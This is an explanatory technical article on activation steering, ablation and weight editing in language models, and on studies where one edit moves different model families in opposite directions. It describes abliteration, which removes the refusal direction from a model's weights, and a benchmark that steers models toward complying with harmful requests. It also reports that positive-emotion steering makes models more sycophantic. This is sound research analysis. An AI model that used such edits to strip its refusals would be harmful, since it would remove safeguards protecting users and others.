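# When the same interpretability-based edit has opposite effects in different model families

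## Steering, ablation and weight editing, and how their effects are measured

The same edit to a language model's internals can have opposite effects in two model families, making the targeted behaviour more common in one and rarer in the other. A model family here means one developer's models that share an architecture line and a training recipe, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. The editing methods come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained model represent. Steering adds a vector to those numbers while the model runs, and ablation removes part of them. Weight editing makes a lasting change to the model's parameters without ordinary training.

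### The residual stream and the directions in it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers. In the standard description, given in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up. Each layer then adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into probabilities for the next token.

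An activation, written h below, is the content of the stream at one layer and one token. Layers only add to the stream, so h is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers added.

Suppose someone wants to change how formal a model's replies are. The usual first step is to collect two sets of prompts, one formal and one casual, and run the model on both. At a chosen layer and token position, the researcher averages the activations over each set and subtracts:

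r = (mean activation on formal prompts) − (mean activation on casual prompts)

Dividing r by its own length gives a unit vector v, the formality direction.

This procedure leaves several choices open, so two teams could follow it on the same model and end up with different formality directions. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) take the activation at the last token of each prompt and extract a separate direction at every layer. Besides the difference of means, they describe two alternatives, logistic regression and the Recursive Feature Machine. Both train a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart and take the direction from the classifier. Arditi and colleagues compute a candidate vector for every layer and for several token positions, then keep the one that performs best on held-out prompts.

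That v represents formality is also an assumption. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. Hewitt also built two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Vectors optimized to do this might be considered unnatural, and a plain difference of means might behave better. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" in this context, and that averages of high-dimensional activations are odd objects too. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary formality vector behaves this way, but it does mean that a result at one strength is weak evidence about what the same vector does at another.

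### The three formulas

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards formal text and a negative one towards casual text, if the direction works as intended. Researchers mostly pick α by trying a range of values and having people or another model judge the output. (The same sum serves for function vectors, which researchers extract from worked examples of a task instead of from contrasting texts.)

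Directional ablation removes whatever the activation has along v:

h' = h − v(v·h)

The dot product v·h is a single number that measures how far h extends along v, so the formula subtracts exactly that much.

A made-up model with only two numbers in its residual stream shows the difference. Its mean activation is (4, 5) on formal prompts and (1, 1) on casual ones, so r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the effect of steering with α = 3, and then of ablation, on two activations.

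| Activation h | v·h | After steering | v·h' | After ablation | v·h' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | (2.8, 0.4) | 2 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

Steering moved both activations by the same amount in the same direction. Ablation lowered the formality component of the first and raised that of the second, because it sets this component to zero whether it starts out positive or negative. Zero is also not a neutral point in this toy model, since the average casual prompt has a component of 1.4. Ablation therefore leaves every activation looking less formal than ordinary casual text.

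The weight edit that matches ablation works on the matrices that write to the residual stream. If W is such a matrix, the edited version is

W' = (I − vvᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. Two lines show that W' can no longer write anything along v:

vᵀW' = vᵀ(I − vvᵀ)W = (vᵀ − (vᵀv)vᵀ)W

= (vᵀ − vᵀ)W = 0, because v has length 1 and so vᵀv = 1.

The edited matrix W' satisfies v·(W'a) = 0 for every input a. Arditi and colleagues make this edit to the embedding matrices and the output matrices of every attention step and MLP, along with any bias terms that feed the stream. The stream is the sum of these parts' outputs, so it then has no component along v anywhere, and the edited model behaves exactly like the original with v ablated at every layer and token. This equivalence requires editing all of those matrices. Editing only two layers leaves the others able to write along v.

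### A weight edit that turned out to be steering

A case from November 2026 shows how close these methods are. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradients, the signal that ordinary training uses. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper presents this as a language model natively reading and writing weights.

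What Astra did is easier to follow in Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to get stuck repeating itself, and 93% of its answers ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra composed eight short passages in four pairs, where one passage reasoned its way forward and its partner got stuck repeating the same steps, and took the difference of mean activations. That gave a "looping" direction v in a stream of 1,024 numbers. Then it changed the output matrices of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19, column by column:

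w' = w − αv(v·w)

With α = 1, this is the ablating edit from above, restricted to two matrices. Applying it to every column raised accuracy on a batch of training problems from about 9% to 33%, and α = 3 raised it to 48%. The final version used α = 6 on only the 64 columns per layer that wrote most strongly along v in looping text, and reached 55%. At that strength, a column that used to add some amount along v now adds five times that amount in the opposite direction, which goes well past removal. A random direction gave 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered in this case.

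Every edited column changes by a multiple of the same vector v. When the MLP's internal activations are a, the edited matrix therefore produces

W'a = Wa + s(a)v

where s(a) is a weighted sum of the entries of a. This is the steering formula with α replaced by a number that depends on the input. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, made this point two weeks after the original post, and argued that Astra had in effect combined known steering techniques with well-chosen synthetic data. The algebra leaves little room for dispute about the equivalence, though whether it makes Astra's work less impressive is a separate matter.

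Hsu and colleagues published a method in April 2026 that covers both steering and ablation. It adds a direction v to the activation h, with a strength computed as a learned weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. Using only the constant gives ordinary steering, and a strength of −v·h gives ablation. Because the strength is so flexible, they could steer on several tasks even along a random direction, although random directions generally did worse than extracted ones. Successful steering therefore does not prove that a direction represents the concept it is labeled with.

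Some weight edits act like steering at a fixed strength. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained a small number of weights in the same Qwen model, choosing those with the largest gradient. The changes were concentrated on internal channels whose values hardly vary from token to token, so they added a nearly constant amount to the residual stream. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels. Knowing that a method edits weights is therefore not enough to tell how it changes the activations, or whether it changes them in the same way for every prompt.

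### The effect of an edit

To say that an edit "raises formality" is to compare two averages. Let Y be the outcome for one prompt, for example a formality rating of the reply from 0 to 100. The effect of the edit is

effect = (average Y with the edit) − (average Y without it)

over the same prompts, with the same scoring. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge interpretability researchers to name this target quantity, the estimand, before they make a claim. Experiments that switch an edit on and off, they argue, support claims about a behavioural measure over a set of prompts. They don't by themselves support claims about what an untried edit would have done to one particular prompt. An average effect of +15 could mean that every reply became 15 points more formal, or that half of them rose by 40 and the other half fell by 10.

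The measured effect also depends on the test conditions. Astra's edit raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by about 40 points with the model's long "thinking" mode on. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model already scored 44–52% with thinking off, so an edit that stops looping presumably helps much less in that mode. The token limit matters too. In Syed's reproduction, the edited model scored 52.1% with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 6.7% with about 4,000.

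The 6.7% is not directly comparable with the 15.4% accuracy that Syed reports for the unedited model at the 4,000-token limit. Only one or two of the 500 unedited answers finished their reasoning at that limit, so the 15.4% must include credit for unfinished answers, while the 6.7% appears to count only answers that were both finished and correct. Under that stricter rule, the unedited model could have scored at most 0.4% in those runs, so the edit's apparent harm at this limit comes from the difference in scoring.

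When an effect varies between models by more than sampling noise would explain, statisticians call this effect heterogeneity. The effects can differ in size or in sign, and the difference matters. Suppose a formality edit raises the average rating by 15 points in one model and by 5 in another. These effects differ only in size, and a user who wants formal replies benefits from the edit in both models. If the edit lowers the rating by 8 points in a third model, that is a sign reversal, and the same user would do better not to edit that model.

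The effects of Astra's edits did differ in size between models. Novaknown reports that on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, the edits moved the maths score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, compared with a change of 40 points in Qwen. Barry's explanation is that Gemma rarely loops, so an edit that removes loops has nothing to repair. A reversal requires an effect clearly above zero in one model and clearly below zero in the other, so Gemma's near-zero result doesn't count as one.

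The choice of scale can also change which model seems to respond more to an edit, but it doesn't change the direction of either effect. If an edit raises the share of formal replies from 10% to 20% in one model and from 50% to 60% in another, the increase is 10 percentage points in both, but in relative terms it is 100% in the first and 20% in the second.

### Why "the same edit" means the same recipe

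Two models usually can't receive literally the same edit, although all of this assumes they can. A vector taken from one family is often the wrong size for another. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers and that of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so you can't add a vector from the first to an activation in the second.

Equal widths wouldn't help much, because the coordinates don't have the same meaning in different models. Rotating a model's whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it (with some bookkeeping for the normalization steps) gives a model with identical outputs but different activations. If the two-number model's stream is rotated by 90 degrees, the formality direction moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), and the old vector no longer has any component along it. After a 180-degree rotation, the old vector would push towards casual text.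 There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share coordinates, so if a copied vector had the opposite effect, that wouldn't show how either model handles formality.

Transferring an edit from one model to another requires an explicit translation between them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained "bridges" that convert between the residual streams of two models, and used them to turn an intervention on a single channel of one model into a steering vector for the other. Most comparisons between model families don't attempt such a translation.

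Researchers normally use the same prompts, extraction method, layer, token positions and strength in every model, but compute a separate vector for each from its own activations. For example, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) ablated a formality direction at six layers in each of five models to check that its main results didn't come from disturbing the activations in general. The same settings can still produce different edits in different models. Layer 15 is more than halfway through a 28-layer model but less than halfway through a 32-layer one. An α of 3 also changes activations proportionally more when their norms are smaller, so strength needs to be matched relative to activation norm too.

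## Cases in which the same edit moved two models in opposite directions

Two experiments from 2026 are the best-documented candidates for a sign reversal between model families, and the evidence for the first is stronger. In the first, a published weight edit lowered a Gemma model's stated confidence in its answers but raised a Qwen model's. In the second, steering with emotion directions shifted the preferences of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as expected, but in a reproduction with Llama 3.1 8B, the preferences shifted in the opposite direction.

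### Stated confidence in Gemma and Qwen

Some open-weight models circulate in edited versions that rarely refuse requests. The edit, called abliteration, removes the direction associated with refusals from a model's weights, and its promoters advertise it as changing nothing else. Fafuła (2026) tested that claim in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, using a task that doesn't trigger refusals.

In the task, the model plays a research director at a simulated investment fund. It reads four analysts' briefs and a debate about one company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bets on whether the share price will rise or fall. It also states a time horizon (one, two or four weeks), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a "confession", one sentence arguing against its own decision. Weekly price moves are close to a coin flip, so a steady difference between two models on the same evidence reflects inclination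 rather than skill.

Fafuła ran the task five times for each of 60 companies on each of 18 Saturdays between March and July 2026, which gives 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. The four models were the official versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B and an edited version of each, both from the same outside publisher. All four received the same prompt and ran on the same software, without compression. The official versions never refused in 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove on this task.

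The table shows how the edited version differed from the official one. The 95% intervals come from resampling whole weeks, because decisions made in the same week share the same market news.

| Outcome | Change in Gemma | Change in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Mean stated confidence, 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
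| Share of one-week horizons | −0.24 points (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |
| Length of confession | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Concessions ("although", "but") per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |
| Both kinds of word together | +0.43 (0.27 to 0.58) | −1.17 (−1.32 to −1.03) |

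Optimism rose in both families, in 16 of the 18 weeks for each. Stated confidence fell in one family and rose in the other, and neither interval included zero.

The two changes differ greatly in size. Gemma's mean confidence fell by only 0.008, the same drop as if one reply in six had given a number 0.05 lower. The change is easier to see in the share of decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less, which grew from 16% to 30%. (Qwen's confidence was almost never that low in either version, so this measure can't show a change there.) The edit lowered Gemma's stated confidence but didn't make its bets less consistent. In all four models, repeated samples for a given company and week agreed more than 90% of the time.

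The horizon result looks specific to Qwen, but a floor effect in Gemma makes this hard to confirm. Qwen chose a longer horizon in about 5% of decisions before the edit and about 45% after it. Gemma chose one in roughly 0.1% before and 0.4% after. Fafuła concludes that Gemma had no room to move, which is not quite right because the longer horizons were available to Gemma too. But its preference for one week was so strong that even a sizable push might barely change the percentage.

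The last three rows of the table show a second reversal, which is easy to produce by accident because it comes from adding two counts together. In both families, uncertainty words became rarer and concessions became more common. Their combined count rose in Gemma, where the change in concessions was larger, and fell in Qwen, where the change in uncertainty words was larger.

Damage to the models doesn't explain the shifts well. Every model produced valid output every time. Qwen's confidence and horizons moved the most, yet its scores on basic instruction-following were the same before and after the edit. Gemma did become somewhat vaguer about what would change its answer, giving a concrete price or level 85% of the time, down from 95%.

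Fafuła had registered three predictions before collecting the data:

- The edited models would bet on a rise more often. This held.
- They would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or below. This failed, because such answers made up at most 0.2% of decisions in every model. Gemma gave none in either version, and Qwen's share fell by only 0.15 points. The 0.60 threshold came later, after a look at the data, and there Gemma moved against the prediction.
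- Their confessions would contain fewer words of doubt. The plan was to fix the word list before the run, but this happened only afterwards, so the result counts as exploratory.

Mean confidence was not one of the three, so the reversal is an exploratory finding. It needs to be predicted in advance and tested in a new run.

The two models may also not have received the same edit. Fafuła argues that the reversal must come from the base models, because one publisher edited both. But that publisher has not fully disclosed its procedure, as the paper acknowledges, and may have used different settings for each model. The study also did not include a comparison edit, such as removing a random direction, so other edits of similar size might have moved confidence in the same way.

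### Two false findings that an audit caught

These numbers come from the third attempt. The first was a pilot on two models compressed to four-bit numbers, a step called quantization that saves memory but loses some accuracy. The edited and unedited models had been compressed with different programs. The pilot's main finding was that the edit removes doubt, since the edited model sounded less doubtful and stopped giving low-confidence answers. With uncompressed models, Gemma gave more low-confidence answers after the edit. The pilot models also changed their bet between repeated samples in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% in the final runs. Fafuła attributes most of this to a more complicated prompt and to noise from the compression.

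The second problem appeared in the main study. A chat template is a file that turns a conversation into the exact text a model receives. The edited Gemma came with an outdated template that wrapped the instructions in list brackets and printed line breaks as literal codes, so its prompts were garbled while the official model's were clean. A token-by-token comparison of the prompts revealed the mismatch. Fafuła discarded the edited model's entire run and collected all 5,400 decisions again with the official template. Optimism rose more in the clean run than in the discarded one. The two Qwen templates also differed as files, but they produced identical text, and the input lengths matched in all 1,080 combinations of company and week.

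The template problem is a particular risk when looking for reversals because it affected only one family. Such an error shifts the apparent effect of an edit in that family alone, so it can look like a real difference between the families. Comparing each edited model with its own base protects against many confounds, but only if both models receive the same text.

### Emotion steering in Claude Sonnet 4.5

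The second case starts with *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic. The researchers had Claude write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they computed a vector by taking the model's mean activation on that emotion's stories and subtracting its mean activation on the stories for all the emotions. They then removed from these vectors the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

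To measure preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful to unsafe, and asked Claude which activity it would prefer in every pair. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, a rating from chess that rises when an option beats others. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

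Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors most active on activities Claude preferred also tended to raise preference most when added. They first correlated each vector's activation with the activities' Elo scores, which gave 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". They then added an emotion vector while Claude read half of the activities, left the other half alone, and recomputed the scores. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between these first correlations and the steering effects was 0.85, the study's main figure.

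### The reproduction in Llama 3.1 8B

Anthropic released no code, so Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, rebuilt the experiment for Llama 3.1 8B from the published description. The correlations without steering reproduced well. "Hostile" correlated with preference at −0.71, and 139 of the 171 emotions had correlations stronger than 0.3 in either direction. The steering results did not reproduce, as the correlation across 35 emotions was −0.962 and only three emotions moved preferences in the expected direction. Steering with "content" lowered the steered activities by 4.6 points on average, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7.

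The effects in Llama were roughly 50 times smaller than in Claude, even though the correlation was larger. A correlation measures how closely the 35 points follow a line, whatever the line's slope. The choice of emotions probably helped make Llama's correlation larger. Hong steered with the 35 emotions most strongly related to preference, while Sofroniew and colleagues picked theirs to cover a range, and leaving out the middle of a range tends to push a correlation towards 1 or −1.

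Hong attributes the small effects to weaker preferences in Llama, whose scores span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. But the Llama range, about 620 to 1,310, matches the averages of the eight categories, whereas the Claude range, about 500 to 3,000, is for individual activities. Individual activities in Llama score from about 400 to 1,600, a range about half as wide as Claude's, and a factor of two leaves most of the gap in effect size between the models unexplained.

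The choice of layer may also explain the difference. Sofroniew and colleagues steered across several middle layers, which they had found to matter most for this behaviour. Hong steered only at layer 21 of 32, about two-thirds of the way through. Steering at one layer can be enough if it is the right one. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*) added a preference direction to one task's tokens in Gemma-3-27B and subtracted it from the other's. At a strength of only 6% of the typical activation size, this moved the share of choices for the first task from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign. Their best layer was 23 of 62, and the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26. Llama may differ, but Hong used a strength of 50% and got a shift of only a few Elo points, so layer 21 could be too late.

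### Why the sign might have flipped

Hong attributes the sign to which activities are included in the average. In this explanation, positive emotions make Llama like helpful and engaging activities a little more but aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones much less, so the average falls. A blog post on the work, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, presents this explanation under the heading "A Safety Alignment Story".

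The main evidence is an earlier, smaller run on the same Llama model, which used four categories of activity, only one of them negative. All ten steered emotions had the expected sign in that run, and "grateful" raised the average by 0.5. The full run had eight categories, three of them negative, and "grateful" lowered the average by 4.5. The two runs' emotion vectors were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.95.

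A example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a positive emotion raises every ordinary activity by 2 points and lowers every negative one by 5. If one in four categories of activity is negative, the average change is (3×2 − 5)/4 = +0.25. If three in eight are negative, it is (5×2 − 3×5)/8 = −0.625, so the average changes sign even though each activity responds the same way in both cases.

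This explanation is plausible, but Hong doesn't give the per-category figures needed to test it. One of the plots also fits it poorly. Steering with "content" lowered most activities, but only three-eighths of the activities are in the three negative categories, so some ordinary activities must have fallen too.

Elo scoring complicates Hong's explanation further, because any points one activity gains are lost by its opponent. (The eight category averages in Llama fit this, because together they average 1,000, every activity's starting score.) Reordering activities within the steered half would leave that half's average unchanged, so the average can fall only if steered activities lose points to unsteered ones. Hong's explanation therefore holds only if the steered unsafe activities lose more points to the unsteered half than the steered helpful ones win from it. That could well be true, and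 the data to check it should already exist.

Another possible explanation is that adding these vectors suppresses the concepts they detect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions in individual attention heads of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models that reliably detect a concept but suppress it when added. Hong's result is similar in that the "content" vector is more active on activities that Llama prefers, yet adding it lowers preference. But almost identical vectors had the expected sign in the smaller run, which suggests that the reversal comes from the list of activities rather than the vectors.

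Even if the list explains why the sign of Llama's effect changed between runs, it doesn't explain why Claude's effect was positive, because the Claude experiment used the same eight categories. The model is only one of the differences between the two experiments that could explain it. The original study doesn't specify the Elo settings, how it split the activities into halves, or exactly which tokens it steered, so Hong had to choose all three. There is also no uncertainty interval for the small changes in Llama, and no comparison with random vectors.

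Hong had screened several open models in the smaller run and picked Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was the only one that steered correctly in both directions, which makes the result even stranger.

### Emotion experiments that kept the expected sign

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) is the most useful comparison because it includes the same Llama checkpoint. Berg and Kaiser built one direction from passages about good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread. They then gave the model short descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and steered it during only one of them. Afterwards, they turned steering off and had the model choose where to continue.

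Positive steering made the steered place more attractive to five models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B. This held even when the descriptions were identical in every condition. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no robust effect, and Berg and Kaiser report no model in which the effect reversed.

So Llama 3.1 8B doesn't generally avoid whatever accompanies a positive emotion. A large gap in steering strength doesn't explain the different sign, because the full strength for Llama was 60% of the typical activation size, close to Hong's 50%. But Berg and Kaiser steered at layer 16 instead of layer 21, and none of their places was unsafe. The result fits Hong's explanation and a problem with layer 21 equally well.

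Several other experiments also kept the expected sign, though with different outcomes:

- *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that positive emotions make Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B more sycophantic, as they do Claude.
- In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), emotion vectors strengthened the intended emotion in text from Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models.
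- *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the expected direction in all nine models it covers, although its figures are changes in emotion activations, which are a less demanding test than changes in behaviour.
- *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering towards joy worked in Qwen2.5-Omni (+0.549 on a scale of measured joy) and Phi-4-Multimodal (+0.415) but had no detectable effect in MiniCPM-o (+0.022).

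None of these studies repeats the experiment with the 64 activities, so none directly contradicts Hong. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in method. It recovered the split between positive and negative emotions in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, at different depths, but did not steer the models.

### Two weaker candidates

*Under Pressure* (2026) describes a reversal between a 2-billion-parameter model and a 0.8-billion-parameter one. The test measured how often each model took a shortcut when it had to choose between two options. In the larger model, a "pressure" vector raised this rate from 51.8% to 58.7%, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 44.8%. In the smaller model, pressure lowered the rate from 15.8% to 11.8%, and calm raised it to 27.2%. Both effects reversed, which is more striking than a single reversal, but the test used only four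 prompts, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. The nominal strength was also the same in both models, which may have made the relative dose larger in one of them.

The other candidate doesn't clearly show opposite effects. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies a direction linked to models giving up their answers. Ablating it in Qwen-7B cut the share of answers that flipped by 4.8 percentage points, with an interval that excludes zero. In Llama-8B, the share rose by 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +4.8. Because that increase isn't clearly above zero, the paper rightly treats the Llama result as a failure to replicate.

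### What can be claimed about the checkpoints

Replacing the official Gemma-4-26B checkpoint with the edited version slightly lowers stated confidence on this one Polish-language task, while the same replacement for Qwen3-30B clearly raises it. Showing that Gemma and Qwen models in general respond in opposite ways to losing the refusal direction would require a known editing procedure and more than one checkpoint per family.

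Steering with positive emotion vectors raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's average preference for the steered activities, by hundreds of Elo points in the clearest examples. Hong's results for Llama 3.1 8B show only that steering at layer 21 shifts the average slightly, and that the direction of the shift differs between a list of activities in four categories and a list in eight. Establishing a difference between Claude and Llama would require results for each category in both models, with steering at comparable layers and strengths.

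## How much the effect of an edit varies across many models

An edit often works less well outside the model it was developed on, and how often this happens affects how surprising a reversal is. Since 2025, several studies have each applied one editing method to 3 to 36 models. They mostly found a clear effect in some models and little or none in others. A few results may be reversals, but many of the studies measure success in a way that would hide one.

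### Three methods on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey. It re-tested three methods that their inventors had tried on only a few models. It sorts its 36 models into 14 families, but counts Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 separately. Grouped by developer and architecture line, the models form nine families.

One of the methods, DoLa, is a relative of steering that leaves the activations alone and changes how the model chooses its next token. DoLa turns an earlier layer's activation into probabilities as well as the last layer's, picking the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each candidate token by

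log(final probability ÷ earlier probability)

and turns the scores back into probabilities. Tokens that became more likely in the late layers gain from this. The rationale is that factual knowledge enters late, so the late change should favour true answers. A cutoff removes very unlikely tokens.

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models, using two multiple-choice benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and in FACTOR the model has to pick the factually correct continuation of a news passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the best DoLa settings for each model.

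| Model | TruthfulQA, unmodified | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, unmodified | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
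| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

Only Llama 1, the family DoLa was introduced on, improved on both tests by more than a point. Pythia's score rose on one test and fell on the other.

DoLa seems to have opposite effects on Llama 1 7B and Qwen 2 72B on TruthfulQA. With DoLa, the Llama model answered 50 more questions correctly, and the Qwen model answered 41 fewer correctly. Da Silva and colleagues give no intervals for these changes, but if we treat the scores as independent samples, the changes are about 2.7 and 2.1 standard errors from zero.

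The Llama gain appears only when the cutoff is switched off. At all five other cutoffs, including the one used in the original DoLa paper, Llama 1 7B scored slightly below its unmodified accuracy. A second TruthfulQA score, based on the probability that a model gives to all the correct answers, shows the contrast more consistently. At every setting tried, Llama 1 7B gained on this score and Qwen 2 72B lost. With the settings in the table, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.52 in Llama and fell from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen. The Qwen model is also ten times larger and from a newer generation, so family isn't the only possible explanation.

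The result for the smaller Qwen model is less certain. The main results show a fall from 39% to 37%, but an appendix shows a rise from 35.5% to 37.3%. All three of the appendix's TruthfulQA scores for the "unmodified" model match, to four decimals, the scores for DoLa restricted to early layers. A copying error seems likely, which would make the fall the correct result.

DoLa's original results also contained a scoring error, because the evaluation skipped the step that turns scores back into probabilities. The raw scores were all positive and were summed over an answer's tokens, so longer answers got higher totals, which helped whenever the longest answer was correct. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the bias by adding a constant to every raw score of the unmodified Llama 1 7B. Its accuracy rose from 25.7% to 31.8%, exactly what DoLa achieves with correct scoring. The faulty scoring also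 made DoLa seem to raise OLMo's accuracy from 25% to 31%, although DoLa has no real effect on that model. So a scoring error that affects every family can make an effect seem to generalize, just as the garbled Gemma template could have created a false reversal.

### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods try to replace worked examples. A model that reads "France → Paris" and a few similar pairs before "Japan →" usually completes the pattern. Both methods compress the examples into a vector and insert it at one layer while the model reads "Japan →" alone. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention step, and researchers add it to the activation. A task vector is the whole activation that a prompt with examples produces at one layer, and researchers replace the activation with it.

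Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each model's accuracy with the vector to its accuracy with five examples. The table shows how many model–task combinations passed each threshold.

| Method | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
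| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer found | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best settings, about a quarter of the combinations reached less than half of the five-example accuracy. These figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because each is the best result from a search over many settings.

Models of similar size sometimes needed very different settings. For naming capitals, a function vector built from 2 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads worked nearly as well as any other. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 of 1,024 heads. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, but failed on many tasks in Qwen2 7B. Chat training helped function vectors on average and hurt task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and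 found no feature that explained which models responded.

### Safety-related behaviours in three families

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, compared five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The goals were to make a model comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. Three of the methods add a vector, and two remove a direction. For each combination, Siu and colleagues report a ratio:

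ratio = (improvement on the goal) ÷ (typical change on everything else measured)

The denominator is a root mean square, which can't be negative, so a negative ratio means that the edit moved its target the wrong way on average. Siu and colleagues describe negative ratios as cases where the side effects outweigh the improvement, but side effects larger than the improvement would give a small positive ratio. The table shows the ratios for reducing hallucination.

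| Method | Operation | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | adds a vector | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| PCA | adds a vector | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| LAT | adds a vector | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| DIM | removes a direction | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| ACE | removes a direction, with an offset | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 |

Four of the five methods increased hallucination in Gemma and reduced it in the other two models. Across all three goals, 7 of the 15 method-goal pairs had a positive ratio in one model and a negative one in another.

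The sign changes often, but the ratios have no uncertainty intervals and some are close to zero. If an edit had no effect in any of three models, noise alone would produce mixed signs three-quarters of the time. Only the consistency of the Gemma column suggests something more than noise, and the five methods share data and a model, so they aren't five independent tests. The Gemma model is also much smaller than the other two. The sign may also depend on how the edit is applied, since DIM cut Gemma's hallucinations by 54.5% on one set of questions when it acted only on prompts that met a condition.

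Siu and colleagues point out that one side effect reversed between models. Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text made Gemma choose left-leaning political statements more often, while Llama shifted to the right. The shifts were largest without a safeguard that rejects edits that disturb the model's behavior on ordinary prompts too much.

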